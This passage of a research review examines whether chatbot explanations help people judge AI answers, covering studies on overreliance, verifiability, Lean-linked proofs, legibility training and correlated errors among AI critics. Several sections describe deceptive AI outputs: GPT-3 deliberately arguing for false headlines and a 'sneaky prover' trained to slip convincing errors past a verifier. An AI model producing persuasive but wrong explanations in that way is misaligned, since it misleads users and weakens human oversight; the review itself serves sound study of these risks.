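| Explanation and sources | 79.9 | 76.9 | 51.5 |

People accepted wrong answers so readily because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Adding an explanation increased acceptance of right answers by 11 percentage points and of wrong answers by nearly 5. This difference may not show a net benefit, because people already accepted 78% of the wrong answers without an explanation, which left less room for an increase. Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When Theta was wrong, 65% wanted to ask one if they saw only the answer, compared with 28% if they also saw an explanation.

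Sources were the only addition that clearly reduced acceptance of wrong answers, but 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% of the time for those who had sources but opened none. Careful people may both click more and answer better, so the links may not explain the whole difference. The links in the study were also real and relevant, which a chatbot's links aren't always. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a paper on how people question chatbots in real conversations, cites evidence that citations can raise trust even when they give weak support.

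Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One had more than two-thirds of South Americans living in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share roughly half. People accepted the wrong answer 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent. Some readers became warier because of the contradictions, but most either missed them or accepted the answer anyway.

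### Length and confident wording

A chatbot could help users by sounding unsure when it is likely to be wrong. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well ordinary explanations do this. The researchers asked people to read a model's explanation and estimate the probability that its answer was right. They compared these estimates with the probability the model had assigned to its answer internally, which users don't normally see.

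The models' internal probabilities and people's estimates were both scored by how often a right answer got a higher probability than a wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. The internal probabilities of GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini scored between 75% and 78%, while people's estimates scored about 59% to 60%. Very little of the models' useful information about which answers were doubtful reached readers.

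A second experiment varied the wording and length of the explanations. People were much more confident when an explanation began with "I am sure" than with "I am not sure", and more confident in long explanations than in short ones (about 115 words versus 34 for GPT-3.5). But the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with only a statement of how sure the model was, a difference that could be due to chance.

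Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal probability, and people's estimates were noticeably better. A company could therefore make its chatbot more informative by matching its wording to that probability. The participants' own answers to the questions didn't improve, though. Most lacked specialist knowledge, and a warning that answer A is doubtful doesn't show which of B, C or D is right.

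### A chatbot that explains loan predictions

Theta's explanations were arguments that an answer was correct, not descriptions of how a machine had reached it. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) studied descriptions of that kind, using a chatbot that people could ask about a statistical model's predictions. (XAI is short for explainable AI.) Each of 306 people judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, first alone and then with the model's prediction, which was right 70% of the time.

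One group saw only the prediction. Another also had a dashboard with SHAP and four other explanation methods. The other three groups could access the same methods through a chat. One chat followed a script, another followed a script that addressed the person's own reasons, and the last ran on GPT-4 and accepted any question. The two middle columns of the table cover only cases where the person initially disagreed with the model. All figures are percentages.

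| Group | Agreed with the model | Switched when the model was right | Kept own answer when the model was wrong | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 74 | 35 | 57 | 62 |
| Dashboard | 86 | 50 | 29 | 65 |
| Scripted chat | 89 | 60 | 23 | 67 |
| Scripted chat with the person's reasons | 85 | 52 | 26 | 64 |
| GPT-4 chat | 89 | 48 | 11 | 63 |

People who talked to the GPT-4 chatbot agreed with the model far more often than people who saw only its predictions, but made almost the same share of correct decisions. The differences between groups in correct decisions were not statistically significant. When chatbot users' first answer was right and the model was wrong, they kept their answer only about 11% of the time. That figure is rough because each person faced at most three such cases, but the difference from the dashboard group was statistically significant. Every group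 would have made more correct decisions by always following the model.

In a newer experiment, reported in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations similarly made people rely more on an AI system's predictions without making their decisions more accurate. Much of the increased reliance came from cases where the prediction was wrong, although the researchers had not planned this exploratory analysis as a main test.

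### Feeling that one understands

He and colleagues also asked people which three facts about an applicant mattered most, and compared their lists with SHAP's ranking. Of the four groups that had explanations, the GPT-4 group gave lists that matched the ranking least well. Yet this group rated the explanations about as clear, complete and useful as the others did. SHAP's ranking can misrepresent a model, but the chatbot could show this group the ranking, and they still learned less of it than the dashboard users did.

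He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, a term from the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil. As *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarizes their work, people feel that they know how a zipper or a bicycle works, but lose confidence when they have to explain it in detail. Psychologists measure the illusion by asking people to rate their understanding, write out an explanation and then rate their understanding again. The drop between the two ratings shows how much they had overestimated their understanding.

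Researchers can also test people's understanding of a computer system by asking them to predict what it will do in new cases. *Irresponsible Counselors* describes an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people felt they understood a model after reading explanations of it, but predicted its decisions poorly. The study by He and colleagues used neither test, so the illusion plausibly explains its results, but the study did not confirm this.

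Palod and colleagues found a particularly clear case of people saying a text helped them understand how an AI had reached its answer when the text didn't come from that AI. They showed high-school graduates difficult exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Some participants also saw R1's chain of thought. Others saw an argument for the answer written afterward by a different model, DeepSeek V3, which had played no part in producing the answer. When asked whether the text helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, readers of V3's argument said yes 83% of the time, compared with 56.5% for readers of R1's own reasoning.

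Readers also didn't judge answers better when they found the text helpful. When they found R1's reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of its answers and judged 56% of them correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. They may have done better in the second case simply because confusing reasoning was a sign of a wrong answer.

Several other studies from 2026 show how little self-reports reveal:

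- In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), people who read a language model's explanations of technical charts about an AI system reported more understanding and more trust. These ratings don't show whether they could use what they had read.
- In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), beginners made charts with ChatGPT and were highly satisfied, although the charts had an average of 2.4 design flaws.
- *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that sets a chatbot's claims beside the evidence for them. People said they trusted the chatbot less, but the researchers found no significant change in how much they relied on it.

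*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) has a better design for this purpose. The researchers plant an error in a chain of reasoning and ask people to find the faulty step. They separately ask how easy the reasoning was to understand and how much people would rely on it. A reader who misses the error but rates the reasoning as easy to understand and would rely on it has been persuaded without understanding it.

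### Explanations for false claims

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3 deliberately argue for falsehoods. They asked 589 people to rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). Participants then saw an AI system's verdict, either alone or with an explanation, and could change their rating. About half of the verdicts were wrong.

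A wrong verdict alone shifted belief in false headlines by 0.71 points in the wrong direction, and an explanation added 0.32. For true headlines, the verdict shifted belief by 1.72 points and the explanation added 0.72. In both cases, the verdict had more than twice the effect of the explanation. People who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly less misled. Explanations that didn't logically support the verdict were less persuasive, so readers paid some attention to the reasoning.

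Danry and colleagues also report that false explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This comparison may exaggerate the effect of false explanations, because someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation but down by three after a false one.

An earlier version of the study, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), also used trivia. One of its printed examples is the statement "The black box in a plane is black", which it counts as true. The "honest" explanation says that the box is matte black, and the "deceptive" one says, correctly, that it is bright orange. GPT-3's confident claim that the box is matte black seems to have misled the researchers too, although their procedure had each of them check the facts independently.

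### When explanations help

The best recent result in favor of explanations comes from Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 80 people ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, with predictions from ChatGPT-5. They chose the questions so that six of the ten predictions were right. The table shows percentages, and a person "corrects" a wrong prediction by choosing the right answer instead.

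| What people saw | Right predictions followed | Wrong predictions corrected | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62.5 | 27.5 | 48.5 |
| Prediction and probabilities | 55.0 | 35.0 | 47.0 |
| Prediction and a human expert's explanation | 68.3 | 36.2 | 55.5 |
| Prediction and ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2 | 47.5 | 72.5 |

ChatGPT-5's explanations improved both kinds of decision, and the people who read them scored higher than the 60% they would have got by following every prediction, so persuasion alone can't explain the result. A plausible reason is that the questions are about arguments in words, so readers can check the explanation against the question and notice where it fails. Even so, people corrected fewer than half of the errors, and each group had only 20 people.

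Explanations were much less useful for visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing panel of a pattern. Cohen and colleagues had 27 people answer each puzzle three times. Participants got 37.0% right alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's prediction, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, which was either text or a heatmap. Their confidence hardly changed after the prediction but rose after the explanation. In another experiment with 100 people, explanations again gave no significant improvement over the prediction alone.

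Cohen and colleagues conclude that the right kind of help depends on the task, which is probably true. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the explanations for the visual puzzles and the newer ChatGPT-5 wrote those for the LSAT, so better explanations may account for part of the difference between the tasks.

Another possibility is to change what the explanation says. Palod and colleagues gave some participants arguments both for and against R1's answer. There were 25 people in each group, and half of the answers were wrong. The results, in percent, were:

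| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4 | 54.2 |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 |
| R1's reasoning | 75.0 | 54.0 |
| Summary of R1's reasoning | 66.0 | 51.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 |

Two-sided arguments reduced acceptance of wrong answers the most, but each percentage comes from only about 100 judgments, so a difference of seven points could easily be due to chance. The scripted chat that addressed people's own reasons had a similar aim, but it did not improve their decisions about loans.

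Palod and colleagues also say that reasoning traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct, but their figures don't support this. Seeing R1's reasoning increased acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. Their evidence against one-sided arguments is stronger, but those arguments also increased acceptance of right answers more than of wrong ones.

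### Do the results apply to experts and current models?

Most of these participants were crowd workers, and the researchers usually chose questions that participants couldn't answer unaided. Experts have more knowledge to check an explanation against. In Feustel and colleagues' comparison of templates with a language model, for example, laypeople judged the language model's explanations more factually correct, but AI experts disagreed. Even so, the three most consistent raters in each group barely agreed about which explanations were correct, so the judgment wasn't easy for experts either.

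Studies of doctors suggest that expertise only partly protects against misleading AI output. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews several. Umerenkov and colleagues found that a language model's explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they were shown, even though the explanations contained significant errors. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors with AI help made better diagnoses than doctors with conventional resources, but they did not reliably do better than the AI alone.

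Experts may also change their minds less often than crowd workers do. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue samples and then saw an AI system's estimate. In 560 assessments, they moved their estimate across a 25% threshold to agree with the AI only 67 times. But 38 of those changes turned a correct judgment into a wrong one, and 29 corrected an error. The experts saw no fluent argument for the AI's estimates, so the study doesn't show what effect one would have had.

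Mathematicians can sometimes benefit from an explanation they know is wrong. In *Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions* (Collins, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), people from undergraduates to professors used early chatbots to help prove theorems. One participant rated a GPT-4 response as having multiple critical errors but still "somewhat useful", because it contained the structure of a correct proof and named the right theorem. Such a response is safe for someone who rebuilds the argument, as Bryce Kerr does, but someone who only reads it may not notice the errors.

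The machines in the experiments above were right 50% to 70% of the time, while current models make far fewer mistakes on questions like Theta's. When a machine is usually right, explanations can improve decisions simply by making people agree with it more often. Suppose the machine is right 90 times in 100, and people accept the same shares of right and wrong answers as in the invented example. Explanations would then increase correct decisions from 69 to about 78.

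The remaining mistakes may be harder to catch. Contradictions and bad logic gave readers of the older explanations some help in spotting mistakes, and a better model probably writes fewer of both. People may also check less as they come to like and trust these systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 participants in which people with more favorable attitudes to AI were less likely to correct its mistakes.

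When a proof has been machine-checked, the theorem is right, and the risk is that the reader accepts a wrong explanation of the argument. The experiments on exam problems, trivia and loans mostly measured whether people accepted an answer, so they provide little evidence about this risk. Palod and colleagues cite a more relevant study, in which Sharma and colleagues gave people responses with either genuine or unfaithful explanations. When people saw only one response at a time, they rated both kinds as equally trustworthy.

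## What does checking an explanation cost, and can it be made cheaper?

Checking a long explanation in full can take as much work as producing a new one, and checking a sample of its claims will usually miss a mistake if there is only one. Checking takes much less work when a result comes with something a person can test quickly, such as the factors of a number. Researchers have also made explanations easier to check by linking them to code and by training models to write more clearly, but they have mostly tried this on short, elementary mathematics. Asking other chatbots to look for mistakes takes little effort and is often useful, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because different models tend to make the same mistakes.

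### How much a partial check finds

Suppose a chatbot explains a proof in 40 claims, each of which is 98% likely to be right. If mistakes occur independently, the chance that the whole explanation is right is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%. Each claim would have to be 99.9% likely to be right to raise that chance to 96%. Real mistakes probably cluster in the difficult parts. If so, more than 45% of explanations would have no mistakes, but the faulty ones would contain several.

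A reader with limited time might check ten of the 40 claims at random. If one claim is wrong, the reader has a 25% chance of finding it, and would have to check 36 claims to have a 90% chance. If five claims are wrong, checking ten finds at least one error 78% of the time. So a small sample can reveal a careless explanation but will probably miss a single error. It makes sense to start with the claims that many others depend on, because a mistake there affects the most other claims.

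A simple rule is to check a claim when

(chance it is wrong) × (chance the check would catch this) × (cost of relying on it if it is wrong) > (cost of the check)

Suppose a mathematician wants to build on a claim that is 2% likely to be wrong, and a mistake would waste 40 hours of work. A check that catches nine mistakes out of ten saves 0.02 × 0.9 × 40 = 0.72 hours on average, or about 43 minutes. The check is worth doing if it takes half an hour but not if it takes two hours. A curious reader who loses nothing by being wrong can skip the check, while a doctor choosing a treatment should accept a much longer one.

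The 2% is the hardest number to get, because people can estimate it only from earlier checks. The mathematician Najib Idrissi asks how anyone would know that a system was still reliable if people stopped checking it (Idrissi, 2026, *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*). The system might do worse after an update or on a different subject. Some checks are therefore worth making even when they cost more than they save on the claim being checked, because they keep the estimate up to date.

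### Who does the checking

AI has made it much easier to produce ideas, code and proofs, so the people who receive them have more to check. A scientist can get a dozen hypotheses from a model in minutes, but testing even one may take months, so untested hypotheses will accumulate unless testing speeds up too.

Software maintainers ran into this problem early. Willison (2025) quotes the maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, who had begun banning anyone who submitted worthless AI-written security reports. The maintainer compared the volume of reports to an attack that overloads a server, and had not yet seen a valid one produced with AI help. Models have since become good at finding real bugs, including in Lean's kernel, but confirming a real bug also takes time. Engineers who review model-written code face a similar problem, because the tests they can run cover only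 the cases somebody thought of.

The easiest way to check a mathematical proof may be to find another proof. In *Even more on AI and math*, a computer scientist describes an open problem he first posed in 2015. His colleague Ryan O'Donnell gave it to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which solved it in nearly an hour with a proof of more than seven pages. The proof was in the computer scientist's research area, but he struggled to keep track of its notation or see the intuition behind it. He and O'Donnell repeatedly asked the AI to look for faults, and it found none.

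He eventually decided it would be easier to prove the theorem himself. His two-page proof established a slightly stronger result. Knowing which way the problem would turn out had helped, but the work still took him long enough that he fell behind on other things.

Nobody can do this for every long proof. Frank Landymore reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Alpöge's unreleased written version of the Riemann proof is about 60,000 pages long. (Alpöge later said that the 250,000 pages in his announcement were a joke.) Reading the 60,000 pages once, at 20 pages per working day, would take about 12 years.

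### Explanations that let people check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. The paper reviews 29 results from experiments in which people made decisions with AI advice, to find out when a person and an AI together did better than either did alone.

Fok and Weld judged that the explanation did not allow verification in 24 of the 29 cases. Most of these explanations showed which inputs or words had influenced the AI. In 21 of the 24 cases, the person and the AI together did no better than the better of the two alone. They did better in the other three, but they also did so when the person saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. In all five cases where the explanation allowed verification, the person and the AI together did better than either alone.

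Highlighting evidence for an AI's answer makes the answer quick to check only if the highlighted text is enough to settle the question. If an AI says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted biography that says so, the reader can confirm the answer at a glance. But if it says that a film review is positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader still has to read the rest of the review, which may be scathing.

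When people can verify answers easily, even a poor AI can be useful. Fok and Weld imagine someone who classifies 80% of images correctly, helped by an AI that is right only 10% of the time. If the AI's explanations always let the person tell whether it is right, the person accepts the right answers and works out the rest alone. The person's accuracy then rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82, or 82%.

Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification when they already knew how the experiments had turned out, which weakens their review. They classed the explanations in an earlier experiment on logical reasoning as not allowing verification. But in Cohen and colleagues' 2026 experiment with questions of that kind, people who read ChatGPT-5's explanations did better than they would have by following all its predictions. ChatGPT-5's explanations may have been easier to verify than the older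 ones. If so, the result supports the theory, but it also means that nobody can tell from the type of task alone whether an explanation will allow verification.

Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, verifiability matters more than faithfulness. If an AI finds the way out of a maze by an obscure calculation and then draws a valid path, the path proves the exit is right, even if the AI never used it. This argument is persuasive for someone who needs only the right answer, but it doesn't help a rejected job applicant who wants to know whether a model used their age.

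### Does a cheaper check change what people do?

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke et al., 2022) tested how the effort of checking an AI's answer affects overreliance. In five experiments, 731 people had to decide which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path to that exit highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

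In small and medium mazes, highlighting the path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50, people accepted wrong answers less often when the path was highlighted. Following a highlighted line and looking for a wall takes much less effort than solving a maze that large, so the explanation saved people more work than it did in the smaller mazes.

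Other participants got the same path in words, such as "left, up, right, up". They accepted wrong answers about as often as participants who got no explanation. The words contained everything needed to find the mistake, but readers had to trace each step on the maze themselves. A chatbot's prose can have the same drawback when it describes an argument correctly but leaves the reader to match it with the original.

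Vasconcelos and colleagues also made the mistakes easier to see by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall. Nobody accepted a wrong answer in this version, though only 15 people saw it. In another experiment, participants relied on the AI less when a right answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent. People seem to weigh the effort of a check against its benefit, roughly as they should under the rule above.

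A real chatbot can't color its mistakes blue, because it can't locate them. The researchers also put a visible fault in every wrong explanation, whereas a chatbot can give a sensible reason for a wrong answer. Easy checks also help only the people who make them, and in Kim, Vaughan and colleagues' 2025 experiment with a fictional chatbot, most participants who could have opened a source never did.

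### Results that come with a certificate

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Suppose a machine reports that the number 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 isn't prime. Checking this by dividing by each prime in turn would take more than ten million divisions. But if the machine also reports that the number equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287, a single multiplication confirms it. The two factors are a certificate, which is extra information that makes a result quick to verify.

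Fok and Weld compare useful explanations to certificates of this kind. One of their examples is coloring the points of a network with three colors so that no two linked points match. A network of 50 points has more than 10²³ possible colorings, but a person can check a proposed coloring by looking at each link once.

A certificate often works in only one direction. If the machine's answer had been that the 21-digit number was prime, failing to find factors would not have proved it, though mathematicians have other certificates for primes. Similarly, a path that runs into a wall shows that the explanation is wrong, but the maze may still have another way out. Many predictions have no certificate. For example, a bank that refuses a loan cannot attach proof that the applicant would have defaulted.

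A formal proof is also a certificate. Like the two factors, it makes the result certain but doesn't reveal how the machine found it.

Chatbots can apply the same idea to single claims within an explanation. If a chatbot says that a proof uses a certain lemma, it can cite the line of code where this happens, and if it says that a program passed its tests, it can attach the log. Suppose a reader needs 15 minutes to find the evidence for each of 40 claims, or ten hours for all of them. If each claim came with a reference that took one minute to check, the reader could check them all in 40 minutes instead of relying on a sample. However, references don't show what the explanation has left out, and the reader has to be able to understand the lines they point to.

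### Linking a written proof to running code

*Explorable Proofs* (Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that lets readers test each step of a written proof on numbers they choose. One of its theorems is that x² − 1 is not prime for any whole number x greater than 2. A reader who sets x to 5 can see that x² − 1 is 24. If the reader sets x to 2, which the theorem excludes, the system shows that x² − 1 is 3, a prime, and marks the steps of the proof that fail. The reader can see that the theorem needs x to be greater than 2 because x² − 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1), and the first factor is 1 when x is 2.

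The system prepares a proof in four stages:

1. Claude writes a Lean proof that follows the order of the written one, with a named intermediate statement for each step.
2. GPT-5.1 matches the steps and symbols of the written proof with those in the code.
3. Claude extracts what Lean has established after each step. By comparing successive steps, the system works out which facts each one depends on.
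4. The system runs the Lean proof on the reader's chosen number and inserts the results into short sentences that GPT-5.1 has drafted.

The calculated values therefore come from Lean, but language models still decide which line of code goes with which sentence.

Sixteen computer science students each spent 15 minutes studying two related theorems with the system and 15 minutes studying a different pair with ordinary written proofs and the chatbot Gemini. They then described the proofs from memory and answered questions. An instructor who didn't know which tool they had used compared pairs of descriptions, and preferred those written after using the system 77.5% of the time for one task and 90% for the other. On the remaining questions, the students' answers averaged 2.59 out of 3 for correctness with the system and 1.67 with the written proofs and Gemini.

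But students did about equally well with either tool when they had to put the shuffled steps of a proof in order. The study was also small, and the interface may have held students' attention partly because it was new.

Kambhamettu and colleagues think speed was important. Students looked at an average of 10.8 examples with the new system but asked Gemini only 2.8 questions. Moving a slider takes less effort than writing a question and reading the reply, so students tried more cases. The experiment did not measure whether students would notice a false explanation, because the proofs were correct and Gemini had given correct answers in pilot tests. Students can discover that a statement is false by trying examples, but they can't prove it true that way, however many examples succeed.

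Linking text to code can also introduce new errors. In one of the study's proofs, the system correctly recovered 19 of 22 dependencies between steps. For another theorem the researchers tried, the written proof factored n² − 1 as (n + 1)(n − 1), while the Lean proof substituted 2k + 1 for n. Bastounis and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper. Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that readers may give a mistake "unwarranted credibility" if they see that the explanation has formal backing.

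So far the method suits short undergraduate proofs about numbers. A reader can set x to 5 in a theorem about x² − 1, but can't substitute a number for most objects in the Riemann proof.

### Training a model to be easy to check

Training a model only to get the right answers can make its solutions harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), researchers at OpenAI rewarded a model from the GPT-4 family for correct answers to grade-school math problems. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors with these solutions as with less optimized ones, according to OpenAI's summary, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

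Kirchner and colleagues then trained the model, which they call the prover, against a much smaller one, the verifier. In each round, the verifier first learns to predict whether a solution is right. The prover then practices two roles, earning a reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the helpful role and with wrong ones in the sneaky role. The next verifier also trains on the sneaky solutions, so the same trick is less likely to work again.

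In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In an early round, the sneaky prover correctly found that Shawna was 9 but then wrote that 5 × 9 is 36. Two rounds later, it made Shawna five times as old as Aliya and concluded, with correct arithmetic, that the father was 75. A hurried reader who checks only the multiplication will miss the second error.

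After several rounds, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as those of the model before training. But the prover's accuracy had improved only about half as much as it did when the researchers rewarded correctness alone. Kim and Lee put its final accuracy at roughly 60%, compared with 80% when only correctness was rewarded. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax".

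Over the rounds of training, people became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes, although this result comes from a pilot study that the researchers consider potentially flawed. A company that used this method would have to keep the sneaky prover away from users.

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) avoid the loss of accuracy by training one model only to solve problems and another, the translator, to rewrite the solutions so that a smaller model can check them. This is close to the proposal that a chatbot should explain another machine's results, except that training rewards the explainer for being easy to check. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right and the translated solutions got 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for their version of the original game.

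Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" if it ends with the solver's answer. By this standard, 99.8% of the translations were faithful. But a translator could meet it with a different argument from the solver's, so the result does not show that the translations describe how the solver reached its answers. Kim and Lee also didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. The models were small and old, and the solver still got more than 40% of problems wrong.

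Both methods need training problems with known answers. These are easy to get when the problem asks for a father's age. To train on explanations of why a theorem is true, someone would first have to judge many of them, which is the work the methods are supposed to save.

### Other models as critics

The easiest way to help people check an explanation is to have a second chatbot look for mistakes in it. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) describes an early version, in which models criticized summaries. People found flaws much more often when they saw these criticisms.

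When a model produces a promising mathematical argument, Idrissi asks two or three other models to find what is wrong with it, then reads it critically himself. Their objections often save him time, and usually point to a particular step he can examine. He doesn't treat their agreement as independent confirmation, because it gives him nothing to examine and the models may have missed the same mistake.

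AI critics can work quickly. The mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof for months when Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted it online. About eight hours later, Torres reports, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. A Chinese news report, 财联社's *历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开，AI浪潮下将迎来什么结局？* (2026), lists a key calculation that may be wrong and an inference that fails. The part meant to contain the main theorem and its proof was only a placeholder.

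This was an easy test, because Masullo had planned to revise the draft for another year and knew it contained many mistakes. Critics that quickly find some of them could still miss the only gap in an otherwise sound proof. They can also raise false alarms, as ChatGPT did with Karagila's correct proof, which a person must then spend time dismissing.

Using several models as critics helps much less when they tend to miss the same mistakes. Suppose each of three models misses a given mistake 20% of the time. If they miss mistakes independently, all three miss it 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. Now suppose that none of them can detect 10% of mistakes, and that each independently misses about 11% of the others. Each model still misses 20% overall, but all three miss the same mistake about 10% of the time, so they are more than ten times as likely to unanimously approve a faulty step.

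Real models share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Models used as graders tended to overrate models weaker than themselves because they marked shared mistakes as correct.

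Kohli (2026) measured how much a panel of such judges is worth in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, a standard formula gives the equivalent number of independent votes:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For Kohli's nine judges, the correlation ρ was 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. With the same correlation, a thousand judges would still be equivalent to less than 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6 votes. Copies of one model did even worse in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), where ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters.

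Some of this overlap has nothing to do with how companies build their models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, but almost any forecaster will get a surprising event wrong. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that whether models agree "too much" depends on the baseline, since many models get the difficult questions wrong. The cause of the overlap matters to someone deciding whether the companies' models are too alike. It doesn't matter to a reader who wants to rely on the models' agreement, because the models are most likely to be wrong together on the difficult steps either way.

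A real test is worth more than another opinion only if it can overrule the existing opinions. For example, if a reader multiplies two supposed factors and gets the wrong number, the factorization is wrong no matter how many chatbots approved it. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) describes an experiment in which seven models voted on whether solutions were right, and researchers then replaced one vote with the result of a separate verification. This improved the panel's decisions only where the vote had been close. In the main setting, 199 of the panel's 569 errors were in such cases, so a single better vote could not have corrected the other 370.

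## What kind of trust does the explanation require?

Most readers have to trust a chatbot's explanation because they can't check it and nobody has measured how often explanations of that kind are right. Readers who can test its claims need much less trust. This holds even when a system explains itself, provided that other people can run the tests and a false explanation would probably fail those tests.

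### Instruments, speakers and seeing for oneself

Suppose someone wants to know whether 1,001 is prime. They could learn that it isn't from a calculator that has classified thousands of numbers correctly, from a friend who teaches number theory, or by multiplying 7 × 11 × 13 and getting 1,001.

Someone who uses a calculator relies on its known record. They don't have to understand how it works, but the record covers only the conditions in which people have tried it. Tanswell and Berg (2025) mention in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics* that Google's calculator, when they wrote, gave 0 for 999,999,999,999,999 minus 999,999,999,999,998. Millions of correct results with small numbers would not have revealed this error.

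Someone who believes the friend takes the friend's word for it, which philosophers call accepting testimony. This trust depends on the friend's honesty as well as their competence. In return, the friend takes some responsibility for the answer, and the listener can complain if it was careless.

Someone who multiplies the factors together can see for themselves whether they give the original number. They can make a mistake, but they don't need to rely on a record or anyone's word, and it doesn't matter who suggested the factors.

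A chatbot's explanation can offer any of these, depending on what it explains and who reads it:

| What the chatbot explains | Its record | Its word | Seeing for oneself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another program's output | Good for short tables of attributions, unknown for very long proofs | What most readers depend on | Possible for readers with the skill and time to compare it with the original |
| Its own answer | Mixed | What most readers depend on, though the model may have no access to the real reasons | Often possible for whether the answer is right, rarely for how the model reached it |
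| A network's internal states | Fair for themes, poor for details | Worth little without other evidence | Not possible by reading, because nobody can read activations |

A chatbot's explanation is also a strange kind of testimony. Tanswell and Berg point out that mathematicians read each other's work on the assumption that the author is writing in good faith. Good faith requires intentions, which they think language models probably lack. The company behind a chatbot doesn't usually vouch for any particular explanation either. So the best reason to trust a chatbot is its track record, as with the calculator. But a chatbot writes like a knowledgeable friend, so readers easily forget to ask about that record.

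### "Simon says"

Philosophers had this argument about computers long before chatbots. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colors are enough to color any map so that no two neighboring regions match. They reduced the problem to well over a thousand cases and had a computer check them, because the calculations were too long to do by hand.

*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer, who wrote in 1970 that a computer-assisted proof cannot meet the traditional test that "a sufficiently patient reader" could work through and verify it.

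*The Informal Logic of Mathematical Proof* retells a 1979 story by the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko about Simon, an unparalleled genius in a community of Martian mathematicians. Simon proves many important results but states others without proof. His prestige is so great that the Martians come to accept "Simon says" as a form of proof. Tymoczko saw no formal difference between relying on Simon and relying on a computer, since both are appeals to authority.

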